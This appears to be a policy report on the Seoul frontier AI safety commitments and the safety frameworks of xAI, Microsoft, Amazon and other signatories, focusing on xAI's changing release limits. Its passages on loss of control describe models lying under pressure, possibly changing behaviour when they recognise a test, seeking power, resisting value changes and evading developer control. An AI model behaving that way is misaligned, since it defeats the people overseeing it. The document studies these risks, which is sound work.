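# Safety frameworks of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other Western signatories of the Seoul commitments

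## The Seoul commitments and the companies that signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments co-hosted. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined shortly before that summit.

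Three of the first sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had a safety framework. Apart from Meta, the other Western signatories are xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Nvidia and Magic. Some of them wrote much lighter frameworks than the three leading labs. A lighter framework may suit a company whose models pose smaller risks, or it may do only the minimum the company promised. To tell which, one has to know what these frameworks are for and exactly what the companies promised.

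### How a safety framework works

Most large AI developers have ordinary policies on issues such as bias, privacy and illegal content. A safety framework adds a layer for a few extreme dangers, including some that no model yet poses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body to which Amazon and Microsoft belong, gives the usual grounds for including a danger: the model adds to what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale (affecting many people or causing tens of billions of dollars in economic damage), there is a credible path to it, and it could come too fast to stop or undo.

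Roughly, the company first names a danger and works out how somebody could use a model to cause it. It then writes down what a model would have to be able to do for that to happen, which becomes a capability threshold, and tests each new model against it. If a model falls short of the threshold, it can go ahead under the company's normal rules. If it reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, and holds the model back if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The Forum describes this as an "if-then" structure. Its advantage is that the company can put off heavy protections until a model needs them, having settled in advance what will trigger them.

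Many frameworks start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model could, for example, guide someone with little laboratory experience through growing a known pathogen. The other common risks are cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, for instance by taking over AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a fairly typical capability threshold, the lower of its two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them to potentially catastrophic effect.

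"Significantly help" refers to uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. If novices get 10% of the steps of a laboratory procedure right with a search engine and 40% with the model, the uplift is 30 percentage points. The result depends heavily on which tools the comparison group may use, and companies differ on this. The Forum reports that Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline. A baseline of current tools rises each time a rival releases something stronger, so a company that trails its rivals could find little uplift in a model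 that would have crossed the threshold against a fixed baseline. The Forum itself warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, none of them over any company's threshold, add up to a large one.

Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, and restrict who gets access. They also guard the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could copy and run without the other protections. Anthropic (2026) cites its filters for chemical and biological weapons content, which it developed because its policy required stronger protection.

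The company must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A risk acceptance criterion is the test result that a model must achieve before the company will release it. For example, a company might require the model to refuse at least 99 of every 100 test requests for help with a weapon. Outsiders can check a decision against that number only if the company also discloses the test, and the number shows little if the test is easy. Most companies avoid such figures; METR singles out xAI and Magic for their reliance on quantitative benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead lists considerations, including how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will deploy the model and what comparable models already offer, and acknowledges that the assessment will often be partly subjective.

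Companies that publish test results usually do so in a model card, a document released with a model that reports its abilities, limits and safety tests. A card might give the model's score on a set of virology questions and the share of harmful requests the model refused. The card is often the only public evidence that the company did what its framework promised for a particular model.

OpenAI went through most of this sequence in public in the summer of 2026. Under its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after testing an unreleased model named Astra, the company could not rule out that it had reached this level. OpenAI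 tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

The logic is harder to apply when test results are unclear, which seems to be common. After two and a half years with its own policy, Anthropic reported that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. A less cautious company could treat the same results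 as permission to go ahead.

### What the companies promised

The full text is short and is reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agree to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly and to publish, by the French summit, a safety framework "focused on severe risks" that shows how they have done so. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover the effective identification, assessment and management of risks, paragraph VI covers accountability within the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency towards outsiders.

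| Paragraph | What the company undertakes | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training; how much use to make of outside evaluations |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risk would be intolerable, and to check whether a model has breached them or is close | Which risks count as severe; where the thresholds lie; how much say its home government has |
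| III | To explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | Which measures, and how strong |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model meets a threshold, and to go on only if the remaining risk is below it | The judgement that the remaining risk is below it |
| V | To keep investing in better assessment, thresholds and safeguards | How much to invest |
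| VI | To adhere to paragraphs I to V and assign roles, responsibilities and resources | What counts as sufficient resources |
| VII | To report publicly on how it carries all this out | What to withhold as dangerous or as commercially sensitive, if disclosure would do too little public good |
| VIII | To explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence | Whether outsiders play any part at all |

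Publication is the most definite of these duties, because anyone can check whether a company had a public document on severe risks by the opening of the French summit. A company may later change its approach, but it must then say so publicly and give its reasons. This second duty is nearly as definite, though people mention it less.

In paragraph IV, which has the strongest wording in the text, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), put this promise near the top and quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed it as a commitment to halt dangerous models until the companies can make them safe. Although the promise is unconditional on paper, it is only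 as strict as the threshold that the same company wrote under paragraph II, and it takes effect only when that company concludes that its safeguards have failed. The text does not name any danger that a threshold must cover, not even CBRN. A company with a very high or vague threshold could therefore comply with paragraph IV for years without holding back a model.

A note at the end of the document limits this freedom somewhat. Companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment setting, but "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Paragraph II adds that companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. These sentences use "should" where the main duties use "will", so they are probably better read as expectations than as promises.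 Outside readers can still judge a framework by them, and not every framework meets them well. METR compared the twelve frameworks public in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. A framework without capability thresholds does not by itself breach paragraph II, since a company may define its thresholds in another way, but it leaves open what the company used instead.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models." Read strictly, this definition covers only the few best models in the world at a given time. A company whose models are a year behind could argue that it only has to publish a framework for now. The commitments do not specify who decides whether a model qualifies. They also refer to the companies' own models ("their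 frontier AI models and systems") and do not address a cloud company's obligations for other developers' models that it hosts.

Alongside the numbered paragraphs, the signatories affirm existing good practices: internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), work towards sharing information, investment in cybersecurity, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, public reporting of what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on large global problems. None of these has a deadline. The promise of public reporting is the closest the text comes to requiring model cards.

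The commitments carry no penalties, and no body is responsible for checking compliance. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that some observers criticised the commitments for being voluntary. Several supporters also wanted more. Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, speaking as safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the French meeting. They gave help in acquiring chemical or biological weapons as one example of a severe risk. Shared thresholds would have removed much of the discretion in paragraph II. Laws in the EU, California and New York have since made parts of the commitments legally binding on some developers.

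Governments have also continued to collect voluntary pledges. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that xAI, Nvidia and four other companies signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits in September 2026, and that the government announced no means of enforcing it. That November, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which lists the Seoul commitments among the groundwork for cooperation. Amazon is not listed as a signatory to either pledge.

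### Who signed

Eleven of the first sixteen signatories were Western: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI and Inflection AI. The other five were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new signatories were added to the list on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The four were listed three days before the deadline, the French summit that opened in Paris on 10 February.

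The leading labs already had safety frameworks when the Seoul commitments were announced. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. All three documents follow the if-then pattern, and each company has revised its own at least once since. The Seoul text largely described what these companies were already doing, but most of the other signatories had to produce something new.

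The nine others are in different lines of business. Four of them are mainly model developers. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, builds the Grok models for the general public and is the most similar of the nine to the leading labs. Mistral AI is a French developer that releases many of its models for anyone to download, after which it cannot withdraw them or filter their use. Magic is a small Californian company working on models that write code, and it says it aims to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and programming. Inflection AI made a consumer chatbot, but two months before the Seoul summit Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to business customers.

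Microsoft and Amazon are primarily cloud companies. They build their own models, but they also rent out computing power and sell access to models from other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A framework that covers only their own models may therefore leave out the most capable models on their platforms.

Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, dominant in the processors that other companies use to train and run AI, though it also publishes models. Cohere, a Canadian company, and IBM sell models and software to businesses and public bodies, mostly for internal use. Their customers worry more about leaked data and biased decisions than about pathogens. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, expressed similar priorities in his statement for the Seoul press release, which included misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop among the "most pressing concerns". He wanted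 companies to consider all possible risks but focus their effort on those most likely to cause problems. This approach is reasonable for a business supplier, but it is not obviously what the signatories meant by a framework "focused on severe risks".

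## When the frameworks were published and which are missing

Nine Western companies (the wider signatories) signed the Seoul commitments besides the leading labs and Meta. Six have published a safety framework: Magic, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia. IBM, Mistral and Inflection had not when outside organisations last checked. Three of the six frameworks seem to have appeared between 8 and 10 February 2025, at the very end of the period allowed, and xAI's was an unfinished draft.

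The Seoul text gives no calendar date for the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, treated 10 February 2025, the opening day of the French summit, as the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, used the same date.

| Company | First publication | Days from the summit's opening | Latest known version | Status at the latest check |
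|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 2024 | At least 41 before | Original | Published (late 2025) |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 2 before | February 2026 | Published (February 2026) |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | About 1 before | Original | Published (late 2025) |
| xAI | Draft 10 February 2025; full text 20 August 2025 | 0 for the draft; 191 after for the full text | 30 June 2026 | Published (June 2026) |
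| Cohere | February 2025, day unknown | Uncertain | Original | Published (late 2025) |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Uncertain | Original | Published (late 2025) |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices only | None | None | No framework (late 2025) |
| Mistral AI | None | None | None | No full framework (June 2026) |
| Inflection AI | None | None | None | No framework (late 2025) |

The entries for late 2025 are based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of what the signatories have published. The index would not include anything companies have published since then.

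### How firm the dates are

Some of these dates are more certain than others. The page footers of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) give only the month. Its change log gives 8 February, but the 8 is in square brackets, which look like a leftover placeholder, and the log in the next edition omits the day. Amazon's framework has no printed date, but its file name contains "2-7" and "final 2-9", which probably means that a version from Friday 7 February became final on Sunday, the day before the summit. Cohere's file name gives the month but not the day. The best evidence for Nvidia's date is that METR (2025) already listed its framework in March.

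The companies that signed in May 2024 had 265 days to write a framework. Microsoft published its framework two days before the deadline, and Amazon about one day before. The deadline probably prompted them to publish. Microsoft writes that its framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, and Amazon describes its own as consistent with them. xAI's draft came out on the day of the deadline but does not mention the commitments.

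Magic is the only one of the six that was clearly early, but this is weak evidence of how it treats deadlines. It had already met the main duty, publishing a policy, when it joined the commitments in February 2025. Nvidia joined at the same time and formally had three days to comply.

A late publication date is also weak evidence that the work was hurried. Amazon thanks METR for feedback during its framework's development, so at least one outside organisation saw the text before the final weekend. The dates are even weaker evidence of quality. Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Nvidia had all published frameworks by March 2025, but METR found capability thresholds only in Microsoft's and Amazon's.

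### xAI's missed update

xAI published eight pages with the word "draft" across each of them. It expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and it planned to release an updated version "within three months". The draft has no printed date, but press reports put the end of the three months at 10 May 2025, which fits publication on 10 February.

No update came. The Midas Project pointed this out, and two news reports followed within days: *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) on 13 May and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) a day later. xAI seems not to have replied publicly. AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, a short summary of the first report, states that xAI gave no official explanation. This is a weak source, but no known statement from xAI contradicts it.

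In July xAI released Grok 4, its new flagship model, without a system card (also called a model card), according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The draft was still the company's only framework, and it excluded Grok 4 if development of the model had started by February.

The full framework is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 102 days after the deadline xAI (2025) had set itself. About two weeks later, the newsletter AI Lab Watch published a post titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The post said that xAI had "finally" published the framework, together with its first model card, and had not replied to the criticism, which had already been on the forum LessWrong for a week.

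xAI has since revised the text twice. xAI (2025) dated the first revision 30 December, two days before California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, came into force, and wrote that it complied with that law. xAI (2026) then put a further version into effect on 30 June. So xAI missed the date it had chosen for itself by more than three months, then had a new text ready just before a date set by law. One case of each is not much to go on, but it suggests that the earlier delay had more to do with priorities than with any difficulty in writing the document.

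The other companies have revised less often. In late 2025, METR's index showed an update for xAI but not for the other five. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements internally every six months, but its first published revision came after a year. That revision, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), lengthened the interval to twelve months and committed Microsoft to publishing any material change within 30 days of adopting it. Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least annually and to update it "as necessary", so it could keep that promise without publishing anything new.

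xAI, the least punctual of the six, has therefore produced the most versions, four in under seventeen months. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning from its tests, but it can also mean that the first version was incomplete or that a new law required changes. In xAI's case the second explanation fits the August text and the third fits the December one.

### Whether a draft meets the deadline

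Whether xAI was late depends on whether its February draft counts as a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. If it does, xAI met the deadline and later broke only its own promise; otherwise, it was 191 days late.

There is a reasonable case for counting the draft, because the commitments require publication and expressly allow a company's approach to change afterwards. The draft was public, dealt with severe risks, and was open to outside criticism. Microsoft also said it expected to revise its first version "significantly", and that version is generally still counted as a framework.

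xAI published its draft on time, but the draft probably did not comply with the commitments. It had "X%", with example figures alongside, where paragraph II calls for thresholds, and it left the choice of thresholds for misuse to a future version. It also applied only to models not yet in development. The Seoul framework is meant to show how a company has been developing and deploying its frontier models responsibly, and a text that excludes every model the company has built or is building cannot do that.

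Nine days after the summit opened, the Midas Project listed xAI among the companies that had not fully met the Seoul commitments. In a longer critique published in the project's newsletter in 2026, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher described xAI's draft as largely placeholders and counted the August version as six months late.

Other frameworks also postponed some duties, but on different grounds. Magic committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. This follows the usual if-then logic, because the work is due before a powerful model reaches users. Amazon wrote that its framework "will be incorporated" into the company's wider governance programme, so this had not yet happened when the framework was published. xAI's draft excluded models based on when their development began, regardless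 of how dangerous they were. It would have exempted a highly capable model already in training but covered a weaker one started a month later.

### Which frameworks are missing

Of the twelve published frameworks that METR counted in December 2025, ten came from the thirteen Western signatories and two from the seven others. METR's March 2025 list has the same twelve companies, with xAI's framework still marked as a draft. No signatory that had missed the summit deadline published one between March and December. The deadline apparently had some effect before it passed but very little afterward.

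The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. These results are harsher than METR's because the Midas Project judged the content of the frameworks as well as whether they existed. Only six of the original sixteen are missing from METR's list of frameworks, so at least four of the ten companies must have fallen short despite publishing one. Meta and xAI are two of them.

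According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025. These cannot be the same companies as in METR's count, which includes Magic, because Magic's framework dates from 2024 and METR's index shows no update to it.

Among the wider signatories, METR's list from late 2025 records Mistral and Inflection as having published nothing, and IBM as having summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies on material gathered up to 3 June 2026, recommends that Mistral "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". This implies that Mistral had at most a partial framework, though the panel had only public material to judge by because Mistral did not return the institute's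 survey. The index does not cover IBM or Inflection, so METR's list remains the most recent check on them.

If a company has not published a framework, outsiders cannot know which test results would lead it to hold a model back, which is the main thing the commitments were supposed to make public. The company may still be doing safety testing.

IBM and Inflection could argue that they have no frontier models, since the commitments define the term narrowly. That would excuse them from most of the testing, but hardly from publishing a framework, which every signatory promised to do. A company well behind the frontier could write a short one explaining why its models fall below any dangerous level and what would change that. METR has drafted an example, an "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", so complying would take little work.

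Mistral has less of an excuse than the other two because general-purpose models are its main business. It also had as long as Microsoft and Amazon to prepare, and its framework was almost sixteen months overdue by the institute's June 2026 cut-off.

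## What xAI's framework says, from the 2025 draft to the 2026 text

The four versions of xAI's safety framework differ most in the limits they set on test results. The February 2025 draft had only example limits. The August and December 2025 texts had two real limits, which a model had to meet before release. The June 2026 text has none, although it covers more risks and describes a much fuller process for assessing them.

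The June text appears to be the latest. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) cited it in August. SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI, which by October called itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). xAI also posted a copy of the draft with 20 February 2025 in the file name, but the copy is probably not a separate version, since it opens with the same words.

### The draft's example limits

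The draft left out every model already in development. According to a disclosure about training data at the end of the December file, xAI began training Grok 4 in about September 2024 and Grok 4.1 in about May 2025. The draft therefore did not cover Grok 4. Of the eight models in the disclosure, only Grok 4.1 began training after the draft came out, so the draft may never have applied to any release.

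For misuse, xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill. It gave the limit for each as "X%", along with an example figure and a score for comparison.

| Test | Subject | Example limit | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory work with viruses | 15% | 22.1% for experts; 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
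| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Professional hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

On the virology test, experts averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, so the example limit of 15% was about two thirds of the experts' average. A new Grok that only matched the best models of January 2025 would have scored more than twice the limit. xAI wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" scores stay within the thresholds, so it would have had to lower the score before release, by making the model refuse most of the questions or by removing the relevant knowledge. Either change would have made Grok less useful to virologists.

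xAI did not specify whether it would run these tests with safeguards on or off. With safeguards off, the score measures what the model knows, and a 15% limit rules out any model that knows much virology. With safeguards on, a refusal earns no marks, so a very knowledgeable model can pass. The example figures make more sense with safeguards on, because all six are below scores that experts or existing models had already reached. Limits that low on knowledge alone would probably have ruled out any competitive model from the start. For instance, SpaceXAI reported 67.4% for Grok 4.6 on the virology test without safeguards, about four and a half times the example limit.

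For loss of control, the draft had example limits on dishonesty and on four measures of what a model values. These measures covered whether the model favours outcomes that give it power or spread AIs similar to itself, and whether it would resist changes to its values. For example, the model's preferences were supposed to correlate negatively with coercive power, meaning that on balance it would rather not have such power. xAI acknowledged that its plans in this area were "not yet fully developed". In August it kept the dishonesty limit and dropped the other four, which are closer to what people usually mean by losing control of an AI. xAI gave no reason, though the research behind those four was new and may not have been reliable enough for a release rule.

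### The two limits of August 2025

xAI replaced the placeholders with two risk acceptance criteria, one for biological and chemical weapons and one for loss of control. It also extended the framework to its models in general, without the exclusion for models already in development.

The weapons criterion uses a private set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Some of the questions are harmless and the others are "restricted". xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

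This criterion limits only how often the model answers restricted questions, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. xAI can therefore meet the limit for a model of any ability by improving the filters. The advantage is that every model needs working safeguards, and xAI does not have to settle the hard question of how dangerous the model's knowledge is. But anyone who gets round the filters or steals the weights can still use that knowledge. The limit also stays the same as models improve, even though answering 4% of restricted questions might be harmless in a weak model and dangerous in one that outperforms most virologists.

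An average like this is also a poor guide to how often determined users get an answer. Suppose a model answers a given restricted question 4% of the time and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 20 times then has a 56% chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. xAI did not disclose how many questions the set contains or whether it includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, though publishing the questions would carry some risk.

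The August text is more specific about which help is dangerous. xAI worked with SecureBio, the research institute RAND and two other bodies to identify five steps towards a weapon at which its models should withhold detailed help: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the relevant theory, and laboratory methods. Filters check conversations for these topics and return a short refusal.

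xAI set no numerical limit for other weapons. It judged the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable, mainly because governments tightly control the materials and the sensitive information. For cyberattacks it relied on the model's ordinary refusals, on the grounds that outside tests had put its models below a human professional.

#### Dishonesty on MASK

For loss of control, the criterion was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Testers first ask a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to answer otherwise. For example, a model might correctly state that a product failed a safety check, but deny it when the prompt casts the model as the manufacturer's spokesman. MASK counts that denial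 as a lie, but doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it.

A model that lies in 49 of 100 pressured cases meets the criterion. Such a model would not necessarily lie as often in ordinary conversations, because the test consists of situations chosen to elicit lies. A limit of one half is still very loose for a release rule. It is the only one of the draft's example figures that xAI adopted.

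The test's relevance is a bigger problem than the number. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". This seems slightly too strong, because an AI that tried to escape its developers' control would probably have to deceive them, and a good measure of honesty would help to detect that. But MASK uses prompts to pressure models into lying. A model that lies under that pressure may be too obedient, so a low score is weak evidence about whether it would deceive its developers for aims of its own. xAI also uses the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. That could lower the score without changing how the model behaves when the instruction is absent.

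xAI acknowledged part of the difficulty. It wrote that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises one. It planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, and repeated this plan in December, but no published version contains any.

### The December revision

The December text is mostly the August text with additions for California's new law. A footnote and page number from the August version have ended up in the middle of one sentence. The December text keeps both numerical criteria and the assessment that xAI's models are less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional.

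The most concrete change is the definition of a catastrophe. The draft and the August text focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December xAI adopted California's definition, which covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also includes a model that evades its developer's control. The new definition has a lower casualty threshold and a broader scope, but it only describes the harms xAI would focus on and does not determine which test result would stop a release.

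xAI also promised to review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using the model extensively inside the company. Earlier versions had little on internal use, apart from a line in the draft about having safeguards before "broad" internal deployment. The change matters because developers often use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can. xAI set no limit for this review, and "extensive" leaves room for a good deal of use before it.

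### The June 2026 text: a fuller process without published limits

For the June version, xAI rewrote most of the framework in the vocabulary of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet the EU AI Act. The text now uses the terms "systemic risks" and "serious incidents", and footnotes cite the code's safety and security chapter. The framework's main headings, which run from risk identification and analysis through acceptance to safety and security measures, closely match the outline of a template that METR (2025) built mainly from the same chapter. METR's outline also has a heading for estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk, which xAI's text lacks.

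The framework now covers four areas: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the misuse of a highly persuasive model in ways that could cause large-scale harm. It is new to the framework, but xAI had already tested for it, since the company's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) included a section on it in April. It is the only one of the four areas without a subsection on how xAI addresses it.

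xAI's assessment of cyber risk changed sharply in the six months between the two revisions. In June it wrote that frontier models working as agents can already provide "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing attacks and carrying out campaigns. This describes frontier models generally, but xAI no longer argues that Grok is too weak to matter. Its safeguards against cyberattacks now include filters and monitoring as well as refusals. There is still no figure for how well they must work.

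The assessment process is now much more complete. xAI fully assesses its frontier models at least once a year and does smaller assessments where appropriate, for instance after a serious incident or when it releases an updated model. It describes five parts to the analysis: gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could occur, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. Protection against theft is also stronger. Earlier versions addressed theft by a "motivated non-state actor", and the June text extends xAI's security goal to insiders and state-sponsored attackers.

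In the June text, xAI also promises that it "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is xAI's firmest promise so far and the closest any version comes to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a model whose risks stay too high.

However, readers cannot tell what "acceptable" means. xAI writes that it reviews "risk tiers" for each category, adds safety margins and considers whether a model has reached a threshold, but it does not describe the tiers or thresholds. A fuller internal document may contain them. In its August model card, SpaceXAI wrote that the June framework "defines the capability thresholds and associated risk domains", and that Grok 4.6 scored below the thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). The published framework defines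 the domains but not the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check that result.

The 2026 text no longer contains either of the old numerical criteria, and at least one is no longer a binding limit in practice. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, describes the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company had also changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. It reported a dishonesty rate under 1% for that model, so xAI could apparently have kept the old limit, or a much stricter one, without delaying the release.

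The two limits xAI dropped were weak, because one depended on a secret test and the other was loose and only distantly related to the danger. But they were the only release rules in the framework that outsiders could compare with a published result. If xAI had reported in 2025 that a model it released answered 6% of the restricted questions, anyone could have seen that the company had broken its own rule. Under the June text, no published score could show such a breach. The June version is therefore worse than the two before it at meeting the Seoul expectation that breaches should be possible to assess.

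The June text is clearly better than its predecessors on coverage and process. A company that followed it carefully would probably catch more risks than one that checked only two numbers. But outsiders now have to trust that xAI follows it, because the text gives them little way to check. The first three versions listed information that xAI might publish, including benchmark results and reviews of its own adherence. In the June text, xAI promises only to document the results of its assessments.

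In June, xAI narrowed one passage on CBRN weapons. Until then, it applied heightened safeguards to requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of contributing to mass violence or weapons of mass destruction. The new wording refers to prompts that "demonstrate intent". It does not clearly cover a dangerous question from a careful user who shows no bad intent, which the old wording did cover. xAI still lists filters that respond to the subject of a request, so its actual safeguards may not have changed.

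### Exceptions, emergencies and employee reporting

The wording of the other clauses shows no steady trend toward firmer or weaker language. The draft often uses "intend" and "could" when discussing tests, yet it has the strongest language on emergencies.

| Clause | February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering dangerous requests from trusted users | "Will allow" for some vetted users, such as safety auditors | "May" allow; adds large enterprise customers | As in August | No such clause; trusted parties may still get fuller access |
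| Release where benefits outweigh risks | Possible | Possible; the example is limited to trusted parties | As in August | No such clause |
| Contacting authorities about an imminent threat | "Would immediately notify" law enforcement | "May notify", if xAI finds it warranted | As in August | "Will" send incident reports where the law requires |
| Shutting down a dangerous system | "Would" | "May" | "May" | "May" |
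| Staff responsible for particular risks | "Intend to designate" | In place | In place; also audit adherence | In place |
| Anonymous internal reporting, with protection from retaliation | "Will allow" | "Will allow" | "Allow" | No such clause |

The change from "would" to "may" in August affected every emergency step in the draft. The new wording leaves xAI free to do nothing, though a company might prefer it because no fixed response suits every emergency. The June text restores some obligation, since xAI "will investigate" critical incidents and will report them when the law requires it. Shutting down a system remains optional even if xAI concludes that running it would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk.

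xAI widened its exception for trusted users in August, then removed it in the June text. The draft's version was easy to justify, because a safety auditor needs to see a model's dangerous answers in order to test it. In August xAI added "large enterprise customers under contract", a much larger group with a commercial relationship to the company, though it still required that it know such users to have harmless or beneficial purposes. It also added an exception for information that people can easily find, such as through an internet search. That is sensible for a single fact, but less so when a model collects many scattered facts into usable instructions, a danger that xAI describes in the same document. The June text has neither exception, but like every earlier version it says that xAI may reserve a model's full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies.

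Under the draft's exception for benefits, xAI might release a model with a high risk of some cyber misuse if it would help defenders more than attackers. This reasoning is sound enough, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. But the exception would have let xAI set aside any benchmark limit by estimating the benefits favourably. Removing it was an improvement, though how much changes in practice depends on the unpublished criteria, which could also allow for benefits.

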